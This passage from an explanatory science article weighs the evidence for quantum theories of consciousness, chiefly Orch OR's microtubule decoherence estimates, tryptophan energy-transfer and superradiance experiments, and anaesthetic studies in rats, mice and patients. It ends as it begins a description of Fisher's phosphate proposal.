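They complained that Tegmark had tested a theory nobody held. The travelling kink comes from a classical model of energy transport, whereas Orch OR puts the individual tubulins into superpositions of two states. The complaint is fair, but it affects the numbers more than the method, because their own estimate keeps the structure of Tegmark's formula and changes the inputs.

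Hagan and colleagues' largest change by far was to the separation s, which they reduced from 24 nanometres to a few femtometres, about the size of an atomic nucleus. This makes the coherence time ten million times longer. They took the new separation from Penrose's criterion, because the gravitational energy of a displaced nucleus is close to its maximum once its two copies no longer overlap.

But this is only the smallest displacement that would satisfy Penrose's formula, and decoherence depends on how far the charges actually move. The same paper assumes that when tubulin changes shape, its mass shifts by a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves, or about 0.2 nanometres. That is about 80,000 times the distance used in the decoherence estimate, and it shortens the coherence time by the same factor.

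A change too small to disturb the surrounding ions is probably also too small for the cell to use. If the nuclei move by only a few femtometres, it is hard to see how a neighbouring tubulin, or anything else in the cell, could respond differently to the two arrangements, because atoms in a warm protein jiggle over distances thousands of times larger. The arrangements could not then serve as two functional states of the protein. In Hameroff and Penrose's later version, an electron moves by a nanometre and drags nearby nuclei a few femtometres. The electron's position can matter to a protein, but its movement also disturbs the surrounding ions. Tegmark's formula for a single charge moved that far gives a lifetime of about 10⁻⁹ seconds for the quantum state, even with the more generous distance and screening that Hagan and colleagues use.

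Another correction replaces the kink's net charge with the electric dipole of a tubulin. Tegmark's charge is reasonable for a kink, but a single tubulin that changes state has no such charge around it, and the influence of a dipole falls off faster with distance:

τ ~ a⁴√(mkT)/(3gqps)

Here p is the part of tubulin's dipole that lies along the tube, about a fifth of the total. This change lengthens the time about a hundredfold. It also makes the time very sensitive to a, the distance to the nearest ion, so that halving a divides the time by sixteen. Hagan and colleagues use 14 nanometres for a, which is half the tube's diameter plus the typical spacing between ions. That is the distance from the centre of the tube, but the tubulins are in its wall, where ions can come much closer.

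The formula also covers only one tubulin. Orch OR needs billions of them in one state, each with its own nearby ions. In Tegmark's treatment, the effects of separate ions add together and grow with the square of the elapsed time, so n tubulins shorten the coherence time by a factor of about √n. For the 2×10¹⁰ tubulins of the 25-millisecond version, the coherence time falls from 10⁻⁴ seconds to less than 10⁻⁹. The faster version needs coherence for only 10⁻⁷ seconds, well under the 10⁻⁴ seconds estimated for one tubulin. But it needs about 10¹⁵ tubulins, which would stay coherent for only about 3×10⁻¹² seconds.

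Finally, water and proteins weaken electric forces. Hagan and colleagues allowed for this with a dielectric constant of 10, which lengthens the estimated life of the quantum state tenfold. Their choice was cautious, since the value for water can reach 80. Tegmark had deliberately left out screening because the particles that screen a charge rearrange themselves according to where it is. Screening therefore reduces the disturbance from distant ions but adds to the disturbance from near ones, which matter most.

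With these values and a separation of 2.4 femtometres, the dipole formula gives about 4×10⁻⁴ seconds. Hagan and colleagues quote 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They then add the actin gel that Hameroff had proposed as a shield. If the gel keeps disturbances away from a whole bundle of microtubules, over hundreds of nanometres, the time rises to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds, which is what the original theory needed. They cite evidence that several layers of water next to such surfaces are ordered, but those layers extend only a few nanometres, and ordered water still contains moving charges.

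| Estimate | Distance between the alternatives | Coherence time |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, travelling kink | 24 nm | 10⁻¹³ s |
| One tubulin, electron moved | 1 nm | about 10⁻⁹ s |
| One tubulin, change of shape | 0.2 nm | about 5×10⁻⁹ s |
| Hagan and colleagues, one tubulin | a few femtometres | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s |
| Hagan and colleagues, with gel | a few femtometres | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s |

The second and third rows use the dielectric constant and ion distance of Hagan and colleagues, so they are generous to the theory.

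Hagan and colleagues also criticized the formula itself. Since τ grows with the square root of the temperature, it falls to zero as the temperature does, yet engineers cool quantum devices to make coherence last longer. This looks like a serious error, but it would also count against their own estimate, since the dipole formula contains the same factor.

Rosa and Faber's *Quantum Models of Mind* traces the problem to the derivation's assumption that the quantum spread in the ion's position is much smaller than its distance from the microtubule. When the spread is much larger, a different formula applies, in which the decoherence time lengthens as the temperature drops. At body temperature the spread is about 0.008 nanometres, over a thousand times smaller than the distance, and it would not reach the width of a microtubule until the temperature was within a ten-thousandth of a degree of absolute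 zero. The objection therefore does not affect the estimate for a living brain. Rosa and Faber do not fully side with Tegmark, since they suggest that decoherence, instead of gravitational collapse, could produce the conscious moment. But when they included tubulin's dipole in the calculation and kept a separation of Tegmark's size, they got a decoherence time of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds.

Hagan and colleagues also argued that the winding pattern of tubulins might protect a quantum state by allowing quantum error correction. Error correction spreads one quantum state over many particles, so that a suitable measurement can detect and repair damage without revealing the state. Wiseman and Eisert (2007), in *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology*, answered that error correction helps only when each basic operation fails less than about once in a thousand times. Above that rate, the repairs add more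 errors than they remove. Error correction therefore cannot preserve a state that decoheres before the first operation is over.

### Keeping a state alive with energy

Lasers stay coherent at room temperature because a power supply keeps replacing the energy they lose. Hagan and colleagues proposed that metabolic energy, perhaps from GTP, keeps microtubules coherent in the same way. The idea goes back to the physicist Herbert Fröhlich, who argued in the late 1960s that energy fed into a large charged molecule could collect in a single vibration.

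*Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics* sets out the mechanism. A molecule has many modes of vibration, each with its own frequency, and energy moves between them and the surrounding water in packets. Transfers towards lower frequencies are more likely. If the supply is weak, the water absorbs the surplus. Above a threshold, the surplus piles up in the slowest mode. The average number of packets in a mode of frequency ω is then proportional, apart from a correction factor, to

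1/(e^((ħω − μ)/kT) − 1)

μ is zero without pumping and rises as pumping increases. As μ approaches ħω for the slowest mode, the denominator approaches zero for that mode alone, and the number of packets in it grows without limit.

A vibration can have a lot of energy without being coherent. In 2009, Jeffrey Reimers, Laura McKemmish and colleagues distinguished three kinds of Fröhlich condensate. In a weak one, the slowest mode of vibration has more than its normal share of energy. In a strong one, it has an extremely large amount, and in a coherent one, that energy is in a single quantum state. They found that mechanical energy might produce a strong condensate but that no amount of it produces a coherent one, as PhysOrg reported in *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model* (2009). The most likely ways to produce a coherent one were terahertz radiation and microwave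 reactors, neither of which is a plausible energy source for a neuron.

Later work has not reversed this conclusion. *Cellular effects of terahertz waves* describes a reported first observation of Fröhlich condensation in a protein, while *Probing the existence of non-thermal Terahertz radiation induced changes* calls the non-thermal effects of such radiation controversial. Even clear evidence of condensation in a protein would not show whether a microtubule could reach the coherent regime using the cell's own energy.

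The comparison with lasers is also weak because a laser's pump maintains one particular wave but does not protect a superposition of two different waves. Orch OR needs superpositions of different patterns of tubulin. In 1996, Serge Haroche's group in Paris put light into superpositions of two waves and found that the superpositions decohered faster the more the waves differed.

*Laying the foundations for a theory of consciousness* proposes that about 10¹¹ molecules of the transmitter glutamate, together with water, form a collective state. An energy gap would keep heat from knocking molecules out of it. The same reservation applies here, because the gap might make the collective state durable, but a superposition of two such states would need some other protection.

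### Getting the result to the neurons

Tegmark also argued that finding a carrier that stays coherent for longer, even for a whole second, would not be enough. If different experiences go with different patterns of firing, the carrier has to affect which neurons fire. A superposition of its states then becomes a superposition of firing patterns, which decoheres in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and the carrier loses its coherence too.

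This argument rules out a quantum state that stays coherent while continuously exchanging signals with neurons. On Tegmark's assumption about firing patterns, it also rules out a lasting superposition of two experiences. It leaves open a state that evolves in isolation and then delivers a result, which is how a quantum computer works and what Hameroff's cycle of gel and liquid is supposed to achieve. It also leaves open short-lived states that act through chemistry, as in radical pairs.

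Koch and Hepp (2006), in *Quantum mechanics in the brain*, based their argument more on size. They wrote that brains obey quantum mechanics but do not seem to use any of its special features. Receptors and ion channels are large enough to treat as classical objects. Sending a signal across a synapse and firing a neuron each involve thousands of ions or transmitter molecules, and both processes destroy coherence. They concluded that neurons can exchange only classical information. *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis* treats size as a separate argument from decoherence, because chance events among thousands of particles would mostly average out even in a quieter environment. This argument is weakest at the synapse, where a few calcium ions can determine whether the cell releases a packet of transmitter.

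Coherence also seems too short-lived in ion channels, the smallest of the machines involved. *Quantum Interference and Selectivity through Biological Ion Channels* puts the time an ion needs to cross a channel at 10 to 20 nanoseconds or more. Electrons, which are tens of thousands of times lighter, lose coherence in about a nanosecond even in cold quantum dots (tiny semiconductor traps). One theory, in *Naturalizing perceptual experience*, nevertheless requires ions at the neuronal membrane to stay coherent for over 0.4 milliseconds, and presents this as a testable prediction. Tegmark estimates that a single ion stays coherent for 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

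It is also unclear what a brain would gain from quantum computation. Wiseman and Eisert point out that quantum computers have their greatest advantage on problems such as factoring large numbers, which no animal needs to solve. The advantage is much smaller for searching among possible routes or plans, and it appears only when the problem is very large. Quantum search would therefore have had to persist through a long period of evolution in which it was slower than ordinary search.

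### Theories that accept fast decoherence

Two theories assume that Tegmark's numbers are right and try to do without long coherence. In *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort* (2000), Henry Stapp, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, starts from von Neumann and Wigner's view that conscious observation causes collapse. He assumes that decoherence quickly turns the brain's state into a mixture of nearly classical alternatives. On this view, a conscious experience then picks one.

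*The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (Stapp, 2000) argues that quantum uncertainty enters at the synapse, where calcium ions pass through a channel a nanometre wide and travel 50 nanometres to the site where they trigger the release of transmitter. Confinement in the channel makes an ion's velocity uncertain by about one part in 300, so its position on arrival is uncertain by roughly its own size. In this account, the brain therefore evolves into a mixture of many patterns of release. The calculation assumes that the ion travels in a straight line, but an ion in water collides constantly and wanders. This thermal motion makes its arrival far more uncertain than quantum mechanics does.

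Stapp gives the mind one power, which is to pose a yes-or-no question to its own brain, such as whether the brain is in a state that will raise the arm. Write S for the brain's state (a matrix that can describe a superposition or an ordinary mixture) and P for the operator that keeps only the part of S that answers "yes". Posing the question changes S into

PSP + (1 − P)S(1 − P)

If the answer was "yes", then S = PSP, and both (1 − P)S and S(1 − P) are zero. After a short time d, the state is approximately S − (id/ħ)(HS − SH), where H is the operator for energy. Multiplying by (1 − P) on both sides gives the part that has drifted to "no". Every term shown vanishes, so the drift is proportional to d² when d is small. Halving the interval between questions cuts the drift per question to a quarter and doubles the number of questions, so the total drift halves. Rapid questions therefore keep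 the answer at "yes", which is the quantum Zeno effect. The derivation does not require S to be a superposition, so Stapp can say that decoherence does not weaken the effect. On this theory, mental effort speeds up the questions and so holds an idea in place.

The algebra is right, but it applies only while the interval d is short enough for the d² terms to stay small. The operator H includes the brain's interactions with its surroundings, and Tegmark's figures suggest that these change the state of individual ions within about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Over longer intervals, drift normally builds up in proportion to time, and asking more often does not reduce it. Stapp applies the effect to slow electrical activity, below 40 cycles a second, but slow activity can still interact quickly with its surroundings. The questions would probably have to come far faster than thoughts do.

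Stapp also acknowledges that no known physical law governs the choice to pose a question. His evidence is William James's description of effort as holding an idea before the mind, which fits his theory but also fits any other theory in which attention sustains brain activity. The philosopher David Bourget raises further technical problems in *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind* and questions the interpretation of quantum mechanics that Stapp relies on.

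In *The physical basis of information flow in neural matter* (2026), Onur Pusuluk, a physicist in Istanbul, proposes that decoherence can be useful, because the correlations it leaves behind influence how ions move and how neurons recover. Pusuluk calls the approach thermocoherent, after an effect in which a flow of heat is coupled to a flow of coherence that two systems share. For example, let 0 and 1 stand for the two positions of the proton in each of two hydrogen bonds. In the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, the protons' positions always match. Decoherence destroys the phase relation between the two terms, but the match survives as an ordinary classical correlation. Measuring either bond alone can't reveal this correlation, because the results are 50:50 before and after decoherence, as they would be if the protons were unrelated.

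The support so far comes from simplified models. In an earlier enzyme model by Pusuluk and colleagues, a change in the enzyme's shape spread quantum correlations over four proton sites. After these became classical correlations, they still helped the reaction by lowering the energy barrier further. Pusuluk has no comparable calculation for ion channels, where the effect would matter most to a neuron.

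The proposed test concerns how quickly neurons recover after a nerve impulse. Two neurons with the same voltage, ion concentrations and temperature might recover at different speeds because their hidden correlations differ. Pusuluk compares this with the Mpemba effect, in which hot water sometimes freezes before cooler water, and calls the proposal a scenario that experiments could refute, not an established mechanism. Sutter points out in *New Quantum Brain Theory Suggests Neurons May Hide Invisible Information* that ordinary differences in channels, pumps and ion gradients already explain why similar neurons recover at different rates. A leftover classical correlation also looks the same whether entanglement or an ordinary collision produced it. To show a quantum origin, an experimenter would have to suppress the brief quantum step, leave the rest of the chemistry unchanged, and see the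 recovery time change.

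## Light in microtubules and the anaesthesia experiments

Nobody has measured how long a superposition could last in a microtubule, so all the estimates are calculations. Supporters of Orch OR rely instead on two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers shine ultraviolet light on purified microtubules and track where the energy goes. In the other, they test whether drugs that bind to microtubules change the response to an anaesthetic.

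### How far energy travels between tryptophans

Tryptophan is one of the twenty amino acids that make up proteins. Its side chain contains two joined rings, whose electrons absorb ultraviolet light with a wavelength near 280 nanometres. The excited tryptophan loses this energy within a few nanoseconds, sometimes by emitting a photon of longer wavelength (fluorescence) but more often by releasing heat. Each tubulin contains eight tryptophans and about 35 tyrosines, which absorb the same light more weakly.

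An excited tryptophan can also pass its energy to a neighbour without emitting light, because its oscillating electrons push on the neighbour's electrons, much as one tuning fork can set another ringing. Theodor Förster worked out the rate in the 1940s:

k = (1/τ)(R₀/r)⁶

Here τ is the lifetime of the excited state when no neighbour is present, r is the distance between the two molecules, and R₀ is the distance at which transfer and ordinary decay are equally likely. Doubling the distance cuts the rate 64-fold. In Förster's theory the surroundings destroy the phase relation between the two molecules before the energy can return, so the energy moves from molecule to molecule in a classical random walk.

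In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff and Penrose, measured how far energy absorbed by tryptophan travels in microtubules. They assembled microtubules from pig-brain tubulin and attached varying amounts of a dye that takes energy from tryptophan. More dye shortened the lifetime of tryptophan's excited state, and the dye was about three times as effective in microtubules as in loose tubulin. Based on three to five runs per condition, the team calculated that energy spreads over 6.6 nanometres in a microtubule and 4 nanometres in loose tubulin. A tubulin is 8 nanometres long, so in a microtubule the energy crosses most of one tubulin and sometimes reaches the next.

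When the team simulated Förster hopping through the same structure, the energy covered only 1.5 nanometres. Ma and Wang think quantum-coherent motion is the more natural explanation of the difference. Kalra and colleagues suggest instead that some of the rings are too close together for Förster's approximation, which treats each molecule as a tiny dipole and fails when the electron clouds of two molecules overlap. For five pairs of tyrosines less than 0.63 nanometres apart, they calculated that overlap could add substantially to the coupling. The hopping rate grows with the square of the coupling, and the distance covered grows with the square root of the rate, so a coupling about four times stronger throughout would remove the roughly fourfold discrepancy without any coherence.

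The figure of 6.6 nanometres also depends on the assumption that the energy moves by hopping. Kalra and colleagues used a diffusion formula, in which energy moving at random over a surface typically travels √(4Dτ) during its lifetime τ. With their diffusion coefficient D of 3.15×10⁻⁵ cm² per second, a lifetime of about 3.5 nanoseconds gives 6.6 nanometres. The true distance may be shorter, because the calculation assumes that the dye acts only within about a nanometre. A dye of this kind can take energy directly from a tryptophan somewhat further away, and a tryptophan in a microtubule has dyes on neighbouring tubulins within reach. Kalra and colleagues call the result an order-of-magnitude estimate.

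Much of the confusion over these experiments comes from treating the lifetime of an excited state as its coherence time. The lifetime is how long the energy stays in the tryptophans. The coherence time is how long a superposition of "tryptophan A is excited" and "tryptophan B is excited" keeps a fixed phase relation. Glow-in-the-dark paint stays excited for hours, but no coherence lasts nearly that long. *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2024) puts the coupling between tryptophans at about 60 cm⁻¹ (a spectroscopic unit of energy). At that strength, energy could move coherently from one tryptophan to another in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Coherence has to last roughly that long to affect the energy's path, and a fluorescence lifetime of several nanoseconds doesn't show whether it does. Ma and Wang nevertheless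 cite a microtubule state that persisted for 10⁻⁸ seconds as grounds for coherence times of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds.

Kalra and colleagues then added anaesthetics. Etomidate shortened the distance from 6.6 to 5.6 nanometres, and isoflurane shortened it to 5.8. The neuroscientist Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, cites this as evidence that anaesthetics dampen quantum effects in microtubules. There are two reasons to doubt that the effect is related to consciousness. Picrotoxin, a drug that causes convulsions, also weakened the transfer of energy to the dye, although the team reported this without publishing the data. Both anaesthetics also had nearly the same effect at the same concentration, 50 micromolar, although etomidate is roughly a hundred times more potent than isoflurane. The team's computer models found sixteen places on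 tubulin where the two drugs could bind, all of them weakly. The team thinks the drugs change how strongly the protein screens electric forces, which would also slow ordinary hopping.

### Superradiance

Many tryptophans can also share one excitation. Write |j⟩ for the state in which tryptophan j is excited and the others are not, and consider the superposition

(|1⟩ + |2⟩ + … + |N⟩)/√N

Each term contributes 1/√N of the amplitude with which a lone tryptophan emits a photon. If the tryptophans are close together compared with the wavelength of the light and their dipoles point the same way, the N contributions add up to √N times the amplitude of a lone tryptophan. The emission rate is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so it is N times as high. Robert Dicke described this effect, called superradiance, in 1954. If half the terms have a minus sign, the contributions cancel and the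 energy stays trapped in a dark state.

Babcock and colleagues calculated these states for structures with more than 100,000 tryptophans, including the centriole, a barrel-shaped structure of 27 microtubules that helps to organise cell division, and microtubule bundles like those in axons. If all the tryptophans had the same energy, the brightest state of a centriole would emit about 4,000 times as fast as a lone tryptophan, in about half a picosecond (5×10⁻¹³ seconds). In a real protein, the tryptophans differ slightly in energy because their surroundings differ. When the team let the energies vary by about the thermal energy at room temperature, the enhancement fell from about 3,600 to about 20.

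The researchers could test only tubulin and single microtubules, because larger structures scatter too much light and are hard to purify. They measured the quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed photons that come back out as fluorescence. They averaged results from five fresh solutions of each sample, again made with pig-brain protein.

| Sample | Quantum yield, 280 nm light | Quantum yield, 295 nm light |
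|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4 ± 1.1% | 11.4 ± 1.1% |
| Tubulin | 10.6 ± 0.6% | 10.9 ± 1.3% |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1% | 14.7 ± 1.6% |

The second column gives the cleaner comparison because tryptophan accounts for nearly all the absorption at 295 nanometres. Microtubules also scatter light, which makes their absorption hard to measure, so their figures are midpoints between estimates with and without a correction for scattering.

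A higher yield fits superradiance, but it has another possible cause. If Γ is the rate at which the tryptophans emit photons and Γₙ the rate at which they lose energy in other ways, the yield is

Γ/(Γ + Γₙ)

The rise from 10.9% to 14.7% could come from 41% faster emission or 29% slower losses. Losses might well slow down when tubulins pack together, because this changes the tryptophans' surroundings and holds them more rigidly. Babcock and colleagues think this unlikely, since losses had increased when tryptophan went from free solution into tubulin. But that is weak evidence about the next step, from tubulin to microtubule. Measuring the fluorescence lifetime would help to decide between the two, because superradiance shortens it and slower losses lengthen it. The team did not measure it, and they warn that tryptophan's fluorescence fades in too complicated a way to give a reliable emission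 rate.

Even if superradiance in microtubules were confirmed, it would not by itself show that they do anything classical objects cannot. The two or three strings that a piano hammer strikes together also lose energy quickly when they vibrate in step, because they pull on the bridge together. When they vibrate out of step, their pulls cancel and the note lasts longer. For a single shared excitation, the case Babcock and colleagues modelled, the quantum equations have the same form as those for classical oscillating dipoles that radiate into a common field, so they give the same enhancement of the emission rate.

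The source of the ultraviolet light is also unclear. Sunlight of this wavelength does not get through the skin, let alone the skull. A photon at 280 nanometres carries about 166 times the thermal energy at body temperature and more than eight times the energy that a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. Babcock and colleagues point to the very faint light that cells emit under oxidative stress. But they report that its ultraviolet part is most prominent in rapidly dividing cells, and mature neurons do not divide. They also say its link to tryptophan networks is far from clear.

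Plants do have a protein that uses tryptophan to catch ultraviolet light. *A leap in quantum efficiency through light harvesting in photoreceptor UVR8* reports that of every 100 photons the protein absorbs, 35 directly excite the tryptophans at its centre, and energy transfer from the outer tryptophans brings the total to 73. The energy sets off a reaction at the centre that separates the protein's two halves and starts a signal. Nobody has found a comparable reaction in a microtubule, and Kalra and colleagues think it unlikely that living things use tubulin to harvest light.

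### Bandyopadhyay's resonances

Bandyopadhyay's group, which reported the megahertz resonances behind Orch OR's faster collapse time, has since described a repeating pattern of electrical resonances in microtubules, grouped in triplets of triplets, from kilohertz to terahertz. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Wiest's laboratory, summarises two findings from the Bandyopadhyay group's recordings of cultured neurons. Megahertz and gigahertz oscillations in the microtubules of dendrites and cell bodies predicted the firing of axons, including those of other neurons, better than membrane voltage did. Electromagnetic waves at the microtubules' resonant frequencies changed the voltage difference between neighbouring neurons.

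Khan and colleagues treat this as experimental proof that microtubule states can act on membranes and span several neurons. Ma and Wang call it important support but say other groups still have to establish whether the resonances are stable and reproducible in an intact brain and meet the quantum conditions of Orch OR. Avila, Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Could there be an experimental way to link consciousness and quantum computations*, mention a separate report by Cantero and Cantiello of electrical oscillations in microtubules at around 100 cycles a second. That report does not replicate the 8.9 megahertz resonance, because its oscillations are nearly 100,000 times slower.

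A resonance is not evidence of a quantum state either, since classical devices such as radio tuners also resonate. Electromagnetic waves strong enough to affect a microtubule might also act directly on the cell membrane or warm the tissue. An experimenter could test whether the effect depends on microtubules by dissolving them with a drug and repeating the experiment.

### Why anaesthetics matter to the theory

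Anaesthetics abolish consciousness at doses that leave much of the brain's activity going, so consciousness might depend on whatever they act on. Hameroff holds that they act on microtubules. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently discovered that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed. Nitrous oxide, for example, is about 160 times less soluble in oil than halothane and has to be about 140 times as concentrated to have the same effect. The pattern holds over several orders of magnitude and for chemically unrelated gases. It suggests that anaesthetics settle by weak forces into oily places, such as the insides of many proteins, rather than binding to a receptor that matches their shape.

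Wiest argues from this pattern that anaesthetics act on a single target. Half a dose of isoflurane and half a dose of cyclopropane together work like one full dose, although isoflurane strongly affects the receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and cyclopropane hardly affects them. Effective doses also vary little between species. In 2008, Edmond Eger and colleagues reviewed the known ion channels and receptors and found that none of them, alone or in combination, explained all of this. They did not rule out microtubules. Wiest adds that in computer models the potency of anaesthetics follows from how they bind to tubulin and disturb its vibrations, and argues that no other candidate reproduces the Meyer–Overton correlation.

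That last claim is too strong. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics inhibit luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, at concentrations close to those that anaesthetise animals. An oily pocket in a protein that has nothing to do with consciousness can therefore produce the same correlation. The additivity of doses is a better argument, but it is evidence against particular ion channels and doesn't show that anaesthetics act on microtubules. Ma and Wang also note that the correlation between potency and effects on tubulin has been found only in computer models. Showing it in real microtubules would require testing several anaesthetics, each at several concentrations.

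### Microtubule drugs in rats, mice and patients

If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make anaesthetics less effective. Khan and colleagues tested this with epothilone B, a cancer drug that enters the brain and stays there for at least 16 days. They put eight male rats in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex, meaning it no longer turned over within 30 seconds of being laid on its back. Each rat had three to six sessions before the drug and eight to eleven after. The people doing the timing did not know which injections contained the drug.

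After the injection, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 109), and seven of the eight were slower. But all the sessions with the drug came after those without it, and rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could add 2.5 seconds a day, or about 40 seconds over 16 days, and concluded that the drug must account for the rest. That estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from −10.5 to 14.5 seconds a day. At the upper end, tolerance would add more than three times the whole observed increase over 16 days. Without eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the drug effect was only 13 to 43 seconds, and 40 seconds of tolerance could account for nearly all of that range.

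Four other rats, which never received the drug, also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days of repeated sessions. After a 41-day break they slowed by a further 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as the treated rats after their injection. The study had no group given dummy injections on the same schedule, which would have separated the drug's effect from that of repeated sessions. Induction time also depends on how fast an animal breathes in the gas and how quickly its blood carries the gas to the brain, so a drug can change induction time without changing the brain's sensitivity.

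In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, Li, You and colleagues (2025) used a better design. They compared treated mice with a separate group given salt water, and raised the isoflurane in steps to find the concentration at which half the mice lost the righting reflex. A higher concentration means the mice are harder to anaesthetise.

| Drug | Treatment | Mice (drug, salt water) | Isoflurane needed with drug | Isoflurane needed with salt water |
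|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | daily for 14 days | 12, 12 | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | three times a week for 4 weeks | 11, 12 | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | daily for 14 days | 11, 12 | 1.16% | 0.97% |

Epothilone D is a close chemical relative of the drug in the rat study and stabilises microtubules in the same way, but it made the mice much easier to anaesthetise. Paclitaxel, another stabiliser, made them slightly harder to anaesthetise. At a fixed 1.2% isoflurane, neither drug significantly changed how long the mice took to become anaesthetised. Morphine, whose main target is the opioid receptor, caused the most resistance. Blood acidity, blood gases and blood pressure were similar in mice given paclitaxel and mice given salt water, but each group had only four animals.

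Ma and Wang say that the mouse study "broadly replicated" the rat result, and Wiest's laboratory wrote in *Conscious active inference II* that it had "dramatically confirmed" the interaction between microtubule drugs and isoflurane. The mouse study did show an interaction, but Ma and Wang say Orch OR predicts that stabilisers delay or weaken anaesthesia, and epothilone D did the opposite. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because the species, doses and duration of treatment all differed. But if a change in either direction counts as support, the experiments hardly test the theory.

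The evidence in people comes from a 2015 study by Linganna and colleagues of patients having breast cancer surgery. Patients who had previously received taxanes, the family of microtubule stabilisers that includes paclitaxel, had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first incision and needed more opioid painkillers. Their heart rates and amounts of anaesthetic did not differ significantly from those of other patients. Taxanes reach the brain poorly but often damage nerves in the hands and feet, so a change in pain signalling would explain these results at least as well as a change in consciousness.

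### Classical explanations

Neurons move the components of synapses along microtubules, so a drug that stabilises microtubules for two weeks probably alters how synapses work. Wiest objects that isoflurane weakens synapses through other routes, a protein called syntaxin 1A and the cell's mitochondria. That may be true, but the rat study varied epothilone, which could change neurons in ways that make an anaesthetic more or less effective even if the anaesthetic doesn't act on microtubules. Many treatments can change how well an anaesthetic works. In *Microglia facilitate and stabilize the response to general anesthesia*, mice whose microglia (the brain's immune cells) had been removed were also slower to go under and quicker to wake.

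Anaesthetics can also affect microtubules through ordinary chemistry. Several cause an enzyme to attach phosphate groups to tau, a protein that holds microtubules together. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes one experiment in which sevoflurane raised the amount of phosphate on tau within an hour, and the increase was gone by the next day.

Evidence for other targets comes from genetic experiments, which change one protein and leave the rest of the animal nearly untouched. Mice with altered GABA receptors are somewhat resistant to isoflurane. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* describes a similar test of a channel that releases calcium inside cells. Replacing a single amino acid stopped isoflurane from opening the channel, and the mice grew and slept normally but resisted the drug. Defects in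 complex I, which helps mitochondria produce energy, change sensitivity in both worms and mice. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, isoflurane's effect on complex I leaves nerve endings short of ATP and disrupts the recycling of the packets that hold transmitter, though not all anaesthetics are known to work this way. Wiest accepts that GABA receptors contribute and treats such routes as deviations from a main effect on microtubules. No comparable experiment has changed the anaesthetic binding sites on tubulin and tested the animals.

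### Measuring coherence directly

In a 2026 evidence review, Gassab and colleagues conclude that microtubules are "an interesting but unresolved photophysical candidate". The group includes Travis Craddock, who co-authored the 2023 energy-transfer study. They write that classical hopping through an ordered structure, or differences in how laboratories prepare their samples, could also explain the long-range energy transfer. They want independent laboratories to repeat the optical work on standardised microtubules.

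Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, argues that the next step should be to measure decoherence times in microtubules directly. The argument is based on the distance between neighbouring tryptophans in tubulin, which is one to two nanometres. Other researchers found that a layer of water 1.5 nanometres thick between flat crystals had a dielectric constant of about 1,030 along the layer, compared with about 74 in thicker layers. Water like that would strongly weaken the electric disturbances that destroy coherence, but Echternach acknowledges that nobody has tested whether water beside a protein behaves the same way. The thin layer also conducts protons extremely well, and moving charges cause disturbances of their own. Many features of any protein are one to two nanometres across, so the shared length is a weak reason to expect something special in microtubules,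 though still a fair reason to do the measurement.

One way to measure coherence uses pairs of ultraviolet pulses, each lasting a few femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). The first pulse puts the tryptophans into a superposition of excited and unexcited states. Depending on the delay, the second pulse either adds to the effect of the first or cancels it. The difference between these two outcomes shrinks as coherence is lost, so plotting it against the delay gives the coherence time. Coherence between different tryptophans is harder to isolate because it appears as small oscillations in the signal, and molecular vibrations can produce similar ones, as they did in photosynthesis. Gassab and colleagues therefore recommend changing how strongly the tryptophans interact with their surroundings while keeping their positions nearly fixed, and checking how the signal depends on disorder. Echternach proposes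 repeating the measurements with anaesthetics and with some of the tryptophans replaced by other amino acids. Khan and colleagues suggest looking in living animals for a microtubule signal that weakens or shifts when the animal loses consciousness.

A coherence time near 10⁻¹³ seconds would be long enough to affect how energy moves between neighbouring tryptophans. The faster version of Orch OR requires a state that lasts a million times longer and spans 10¹⁵ tubulins. That state must also arise in the dark, in electrons or nuclei that displace enough mass to trigger collapse, whereas these experiments would measure electrons excited by a laser.

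## Fisher's entangled phosphate clusters

Electrons lose coherence quickly in warm tissue because they carry charge, and every passing ion pushes on them. Some atomic nuclei hardly respond to electric fields at all. Matthew Fisher, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed that the brain uses one of them, phosphorus-31, to process quantum information. Fisher (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, worked backwards: he listed what such processing would require and searched biochemistry for ions, molecules and enzymes that could supply it. He arrived at a chain of steps:

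1. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate, an ion with two phosphorus atoms, into two phosphates whose nuclear spins form a singlet.
2. In the fluid outside cells, the two phosphates end up in separate Posner molecules, clusters of nine calcium ions and six phosphates that shield the spins.
3. The clusters drift apart, and different neurons take them in.
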